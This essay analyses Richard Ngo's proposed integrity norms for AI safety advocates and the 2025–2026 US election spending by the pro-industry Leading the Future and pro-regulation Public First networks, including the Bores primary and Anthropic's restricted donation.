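Under the first norm, she asks what would happen if all ten safety groups in her state made the same choice. If joining takes half of a group's time, her decision alone uses 5% of the ten groups' total time for catastrophic risk. If all ten join, they lose half of it. The first group to join can teach the campaigners something about frontier AI, but the tenth adds very little. She should probably decline unless she has a reason that wouldn't apply to the others, perhaps that her members live beside the site. In that case, she could follow the rule that groups join campaigns in their own towns, and be happy for the other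 nine to follow it too.

If she does have such a reason and joins, the second norm requires her to say what she is counting on. She might write that by June she expects 20% of the campaigners to have signed a petition for outside testing of AI models. If only 5% have signed by then, she has to leave or explain in public why she is staying. Ngo wants individuals to make these statements in their own names, because a joint statement lets everyone who signs it avoid responsibility. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance the frontier of AI, Anthropic's staff would have found it easier to object when the company did advance it.

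Under the third norm, she should turn down the donor's offer. She could easily convince herself that the two or three extra staff it would pay for would do more good than a few sentences at a rally, but she would be accepting the money in return for hiding her main reason for being there.

Ngo gives some examples of such sacrifices. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in case the work made AI more capable. A researcher known as Janus discovered that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, more than a year before the technique became common. As Ngo understands it, she avoided publicising the discovery for the same reason. Ngo gives Christiano and Irving only modest credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another.

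Ngo also warns against treating donations or sacrifices such as veganism as evidence of integrity, citing Bankman-Fried as an example. He thinks someone shows integrity much more clearly by criticising powerful people when few others around them will.

### Convenient virtues, missing credit and the need for force

People can choose convenient virtues as easily as convenient predictions, as a commenter on Ngo's earlier post objected. An advocate who hates rallies can say that she stays away out of intellectual honesty, and one who loves attention can say that she seeks it out of courage. Ngo's favourite evidence has the same weakness, because criticising OpenAI took courage from an employee with unvested shares but may benefit an independent writer whose readers enjoy such criticism.

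The second norm is the best protection against this, because a published belief can turn out to be false. The director could still cheat by choosing a target she was certain to reach. She could prevent this by letting a critic of the campaign set the target. Habryka similarly recommends answering to a few people who will look closely.

Jan, the researcher whose group had kept its ideas for improving language models to itself and got no credit for it, raised a different objection. He pointed out that Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving it on principle. If Kokotajlo had been wiser, he might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. The same is partly true of Ngo, whose readers pay attention because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo answered that he was trying to improve the conduct of a few leaders, who would make it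 easier for others to follow. Another commenter replied that Ngo's examples were still people who had gained their influence through the mistakes he was warning against.

Jan's objection seems right about fame, but funders don't have to rely on it. A foundation could ask applicants which jobs, grants or publications they had turned down and why, then check the answers with whoever made the offers. This would miss people who never got an offer, and some applicants would exaggerate, but it would reward more restraint than the present arrangement, in which funders learn about a refusal only if it makes the news.

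A third reply, from early September 2026, was that better norms will achieve little without political and financial force. Its writer agreed with Ngo that power and money had corrupted the field, but thought Ngo was repeating the field's old mistake of treating a political problem as an intellectual one. He argued that even a flawed regulator has more effect on the world than an essay with admirable norms. He also thought governments were at last willing to act, and that safety researchers might miss the chance if they focused on improving their own character.

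He wanted to divide the field into three groups. Researchers would keep their high standards, while political and financial specialists dealt with legislators, executives and investors in terms those people respond to. The researchers would somehow have authority over both groups of specialists. This is the plan's weak point, because people who hand out money usually gain authority over those who receive it. A researcher who depends on the financial specialists for her salary will find it hard to tell them to stop.

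His criticism still applies to anyone who expects good conduct to be enough. An insurer that had to cover damage by runaway AI agents would charge a company more for skipping safety tests, whether or not anyone at either firm knew Ngo's work. But no insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes. Preventing those depends on officials acting before any damage occurs, and they are more likely to do so if the people warning them have admitted their mistakes.

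## Spending on elections, 2025 and 2026

Some of the political and financial force that Ngo's critic wanted already existed when he asked for it. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties and oppose politicians who, in its view, held the industry back. The network wants light federal regulation in place of state laws.

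Its founders were copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Daniel Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that Fairshake's advertisements praised friendly candidates and attacked unfriendly ones on the issues voters cared about most, such as healthcare or inflation, without mentioning cryptocurrency. Fairshake aimed to teach politicians that regulating the industry was dangerous for them, whatever voters thought of it.

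By December 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It has one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for candidates from both parties. A nonprofit called Public First Action raises money alongside them.

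American law treats these groups differently. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code that covers it.

| Where a donor can give | Limit on the gift | What the money can pay for | Does the public learn who gave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election | Anything the campaign needs, including staff and rallies | Yes, once a donor's gifts reach $200 |
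| A super PAC | None | Advertisements for or against candidates, without coordinating with them | Yes, but the named donor may be a nonprofit |
| A 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | Mainly education and lobbying; election work usually has to stay below half of spending | Usually not |

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Brockman each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic, Public First's best-known backer, has given the nonprofit $40 million. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

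### The gift that could not buy an advertisement

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on February 12. Its statement said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards, and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". It correctly called the group a 501(c)(4) that would support public education. It didn't say that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections.

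Journalists mistook Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action for election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, did the same in its headline. It was an easy mistake to make because Public First Action announced advertisements for two Republican politicians on the same day.

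Anthropic disclosed the restriction two months later, only after Transformer, which had shared the assumption, asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that the confusion probably helped Public First, because it made the network look like a match for Leading the Future, may have attracted other donors, and gave politicians reason to think somebody would defend them if they supported strict rules. At that point Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending.

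Even with the restriction, such a gift can increase how much a nonprofit may legally spend on elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from ordinary donors and must keep election work below half of its spending. It can spend just under $10 million on elections. If a company then adds $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can spend nearly all of the original $20 million on elections. There is no sign that Public First Action had done this by April, when filings showed a single $50,000 payment from it to one of the super PACs.

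Whether Anthropic deceived anyone depends partly on what counts as deception. Its February statement contained no falsehood, and it answered truthfully when a journalist asked. A company has no general duty to correct every mistaken newspaper report. Anthropic may have restricted the gift out of legal caution, without thinking about how people would read the announcement.

But the misunderstanding appeared within hours in some of the world's most widely read news services, and one sentence would have corrected it. Public First could also have supplied that sentence, but when Transformer asked how much of the money it had raised could go to elections, its spokesman didn't say. Bluffing through the newspapers misleads everyone who reads them, even if a defender could call it an ordinary bluff against a richer opponent. A state legislator deciding in March whether to sponsor a safety bill, or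 a donor deciding whether the network needed her money, had good reason to want the truth.

The silence fails Christiano's test because it was useful only as long as people didn't know about it. It was deception by omission, though there isn't enough evidence to say that either organisation planned it. It did less harm than it might have, because other donors supplied the election money and Public First did defend its candidates. In July, when Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, it stated near the top of its announcement that neither gift could influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This was the right correction and had little downside for the company.

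In late June, the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, still gave the partly false impression of a contest between two companies. Anthropic had forbidden the use of its gift in that contest, and the OpenAI money came from the company's president rather than the company.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target. The seat was safe for the Democrats, so the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress.

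*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that Bores wasn't close to being the front-runner at the time. Nathan Calvin of the youth group Encode says Bores was polling in single digits. The attacks made him famous, and by January bettors on Polymarket gave him a 31% chance of winning, against 47% for Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman. *The AI midterm races to watch*, published by Transformer, reported that Leading the Future's Democratic arm had by then spent only $118,350 against him. Most of the advertising was still to come, so being singled out had probably helped him more than anyone's money had.

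Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other pro-safety super PACs brought his outside support to roughly $19 million. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million in support of Lasher, which made outside money for and against Bores nearly equal.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, a few thousand votes ahead of Bores, who came second. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million and helped elect someone who may be worse for its donors. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to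 argue that the network should have backed Bores.

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that AI safety advocates could raise money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." There is some evidence for Carson's view. A person familiar with Leading the Future's plans told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale (*Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to what had happened in the race, though he may have been responding to their anger rather than to Public First's advertisements.

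Even if Carson is right, the victory was expensive. The $15 million would have paid 75 full-time advocates for a year at $200,000 each, more than the 55.75 that the director of the Center for AI Policy had counted in the whole American movement in 2025. The donors might not have paid for advocates instead, but anyone planning similar spending should make the comparison.

### Why win rates mislead

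NDTV Profit carried a count of the results in November, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spent on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

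Leading the Future won more often partly because it chose candidates who were going to win. Before the Texas primaries on March 3, it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans endorsed by President Trump. Both avoided run-offs by winning more than half the vote. Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs. Transformer wrote at the time that Leading the Future was claiming sure winners as its own, while Public First was spending where it might change the result.

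If each of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had an 85% chance of winning without its help, about 41 would have won on average, which is the number that did win. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance without its help, eight or nine would have won on average. Ten won, but luck alone would produce ten or more winners about 31% of the time. Nobody knows the candidates' true chances, so the figures in the table are consistent with the spending having a large effect, a small effect or none.

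The general election is even harder to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) adds that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. But Democrats also won in Texas, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes national conditions as strongly unfavorable to Republicans. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* concludes that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

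*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records shortly before the vote and found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee donors a vote in Congress. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. On the other side, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. They wanted to regulate AI before anyone offered them money, so their future votes will provide little evidence of the money's effect.

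Spending on safe seats may still make sense for an industry that wants to block legislation. A bill's supporters need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so a donor who can get a few dozen members to listen can do a lot to weaken it.

The most important effect of this spending may be on politicians whose own races drew none of it. Kovacevich says much of it is a signal to other politicians. The best evidence would come from comparing how similar members of Congress treat AI bills before and after they see a colleague attacked or defended, which will take at least another year.

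### Gifts from staff

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, federal filings listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000 (Transformer, *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*). The average was more than $12,500 a person, which implies about 70 donors. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth over $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

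A dollar given to a campaign usually helps a candidate more than a dollar given to a super PAC. The candidate can hire an organiser or pay for the message she thinks will work, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help her. She also doesn't have to answer for an outside group's clumsy advertisement.

These gifts also raise fewer ethical problems. The donors are named, the law limits how much they can give, and Anthropic says its employees give as private citizens. An employee who supports stricter rules may also be risking the value of her own shares. But the limit is easy to get around. Someone who has given Bores $7,000 can still give any amount to a super PAC that supports him, and an Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, set one up. Voters can reasonably want to know when several dozen colleagues give the maximum to the same two candidates, even though each gift is modest and legal.

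### Advertisements about something else

One Leading the Future advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". According to the Texas Tribune (2026), it did not explicitly mention AI and referred to technology only as a way to "defeat China". A Republican who wanted tighter rules on AI could have voted for Gober because of the advertisement.

Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that has contracts with ICE. Bores says he left because of those contracts. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. The people paying for the attack are unlikely to have thought working there was disgraceful.

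Every statement in such an advertisement may be true, but it hides why somebody paid for it, and a voter who learned the reason might well feel tricked. AI safety groups have less excuse than the industry for doing this, because most of the public already agrees with them. Public First's first advertisements did better. They praised Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting chip export controls and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety. The Ricketts advertisement is the clearer of the two, since chip exports are part of what its sponsors want to change.

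A safety group could require each of its advertisements to name an AI policy the candidate supports. It would lose some votes by doing so. In one survey reported in June, voters ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, so an advertisement about grocery prices would often work better. The rule would also stop the group from backing candidates who have no AI policy to name. Public First supported two candidates in Texas, Colin Allred and Alexandra Mealer, who had little public record on AI. Its representative said both had expressed strong views in private, which voters could not check.

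### Helping people one would otherwise oppose

A donor who gives to both sides of a bipartisan network helps elect people she disagrees with about abortion, taxes or war. The argument for accepting this is that an AI law will need votes from both parties. The objection is that a senator votes for six years, mostly on issues other than AI.

Spending in primaries makes the conflict smaller. If a Republican is sure to win a seat, a Democratic donor can support the primary candidate who is more cautious about AI without helping the Republican Party take the seat. She should still consider how the candidates differ on other issues. In North Carolina, Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.62 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from a progressive, Nida Allam. A donor who cared about economic inequality as well as AI might have regretted Foushee's win. Hashim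 notes in *AI populism's safety problem* that safety advocates have ended up opposing progressives in such primaries.

Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout work in California days before the November election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). The donation didn't break the terms of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which covered only what that group could do. But it makes Anthropic's claim that its policy goals are nonpartisan harder for Republicans to believe.

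### One company's wealth

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, which overstates the share. The group announced the total on June 30, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, or about a quarter (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Even if nobody else had given anything in the next three weeks, Anthropic's second gift of $20 million would have raised its share to only 40%.

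Either figure is high for a group that asks lawmakers to regulate its largest known donor. Anthropic asks for stricter rules on itself than most industries seek for themselves, but it also wants tighter export controls and action against companies that copy American models, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Public First Action may favour all of this on the merits. A bill that improved safety but hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would test whether it does. The group could prepare for that test by publishing the names of its other large donors. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Public First had already faced criticism for disclosing too little about them.

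Bankman-Fried's collapse in 2022 showed how a single donor's downfall can discredit the candidates he supported. Even without fraud, a fall in Anthropic's share price or a change in its strategy could leave Public First's allies in Congress without the protection they had counted on.

### Scaring politicians away from the subject

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the two networks together are making politicians avoid AI. When either network enters a race, the race becomes a fight about AI, because each has to stop the other from claiming a victory. He reports that party leaders in Congress have been encouraging members not to take a position, and that some candidates refuse to engage with AI policy at all.

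His main example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government body that tests models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

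The groups thought a better deal would come later, and their allies in labour and child protection would never have accepted this one. Leicht grants that their choice was defensible, admits that he liked the draft, and doubts it would have passed anyway. But he worries about what the next politician who cares about frontier AI, but disagrees with the safety groups about copyright or state laws, will learn from seeing what happened to a colleague who tried to compromise.

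Leicht proposes many groups with different politics, so that no single one can define AI safety and no opponent can attack the whole movement at once. He advises employees who expect to become rich when their companies go public to say early which policies they would fund, because a new group needs time to earn a reputation in Washington. Variety would probably produce better ideas. But Leicht also argues that if safety money reaches every political camp, nobody will have a reason to lead a backlash against it. Ngo had defended that kind of backlash as a sensible way for outsiders to limit a group whose motives they can't see. If the plan left nobody willing to object to the donors, it would remove a check on them, and Leicht says he dislikes how it looks.

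### If nobody had answered

The case for spending anyway is based on what Leading the Future might have done unopposed. Eth had expected that, unless something changed, the AI industry would achieve the "approximate political dominance" he thought the cryptocurrency industry had won. He argued that once both sides have large donors, a politician may as well agree with the voters. He also expected the smaller side to get more for each dollar, since the first advertisements in a race have the most effect.

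Suppose a congresswoman thinks that sponsoring a popular safety bill would raise her chance of re-election by 1.5 points. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that an industry network will attack her for it, which would cut her chance by 20 points. The expected loss from an attack is 2 points, more than the bill would gain her, so she drops it. If she knows that a friendly network would respond and halve the damage, the expected loss falls to 1 point, and she sponsors the bill.

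Leicht's worry fits the same example. If the politician also sees a 10% chance that the friendly network will attack her for accepting a compromise, and thinks an attack would do 10 points of damage, her expected loss grows by one point and she drops the bill again. Public First can therefore encourage politicians to act only if it is much more reluctant to punish its potential allies than the industry is to punish its enemies. The advertisements against Trahan were a mistake by this standard, whatever the faults of her bill.

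The industry's money might not have worked even if nobody had countered it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that Fairshake owed its reputation more to marketing than to elections it had demonstrably swung. AI is also far less popular than its investors hoped. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. In October 2026, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

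Public First's founders couldn't have known this in late 2025. They had seen a rich industry announce that it would make an example of the author of a safety law, so some response was reasonable. It is much less clear that the response had to cost nearly twice as much as the attack.

### A coalition with higher standards

In December 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* whether people who care about AI risk could organise politically without becoming less honest ("epistemics" means how carefully people form their beliefs). He had donated to Carrick Flynn in 2022 with some unease, because the case for Flynn was only that he was an effective altruist. He gave Bores $7,000 much more confidently because Bores had passed a law, though Arnold didn't trust Bores's supporters to notice bad character.

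Arnold thinks the main danger is that political allies agree to praise each other and keep quiet about each other's faults. The people who know whether a politician keeps his word are usually his allies or people who are afraid of him. Candidates will also mention AI safety once they learn that doing so brings in money.

He wants some people to act as watchdogs while others raise money. When a campaign needs secrecy, the watchdogs would investigate candidates and share their findings privately with donors. Afterwards they would publish their reasoning so that anyone could check it. They would work as individuals, because members of an organisation feel pressure to protect its reputation. Public prediction markets could estimate how likely a candidate is to keep a particular promise.

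Arnold would also grade the evidence about each candidate. The strongest evidence is having taken a stand that hurt them politically or having passed a useful law. Next comes a public promise, and last a private assurance, which he would like someone with a record of spotting liars to vouch for. Bores and Wiener would have done well on this scale, while Allred and Mealer would have been near the bottom because their strong views on AI were private.

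One reader doubted that public promises are worth much, because voters seldom punish politicians for breaking them. Arnold replied that few politicians will even say publicly that AI might be an existential risk, so it means something when one does. Another reader asked who would hold the watchdogs accountable, and Arnold answered that readers would, by checking their published work. He had no full solution for libel suits. A third reader thought that regulation fails because its supporters ask for absurd things, and that scrutinizing candidates would not fix a badly drafted bill.

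The timing is a more serious weakness. If a watchdog finds in April that a candidate lies but doesn't publish until December, it will have warned donors before the election but not voters. Secrecy may be fair for fundraising plans, but evidence that someone is unfit for office should come out before the election. The watchdogs should also examine the super PACs. In February 2026 a good watchdog would have asked Public First how much of its money could legally go to candidates, and donors wouldn't have had to wait for Transformer to find out.

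Donors would have to do the most under this proposal. They would have to read the evaluations instead of copying their friends' donations, pay for investigations that might embarrass candidates they liked, and help defend the investigators if someone sued. They would also have to stop giving when a candidate or a super PAC broke its word, even if the election was a month away and the opponent was worse. A donor can make that easier by including with her first cheque to the campaign a written list of what would end her support.
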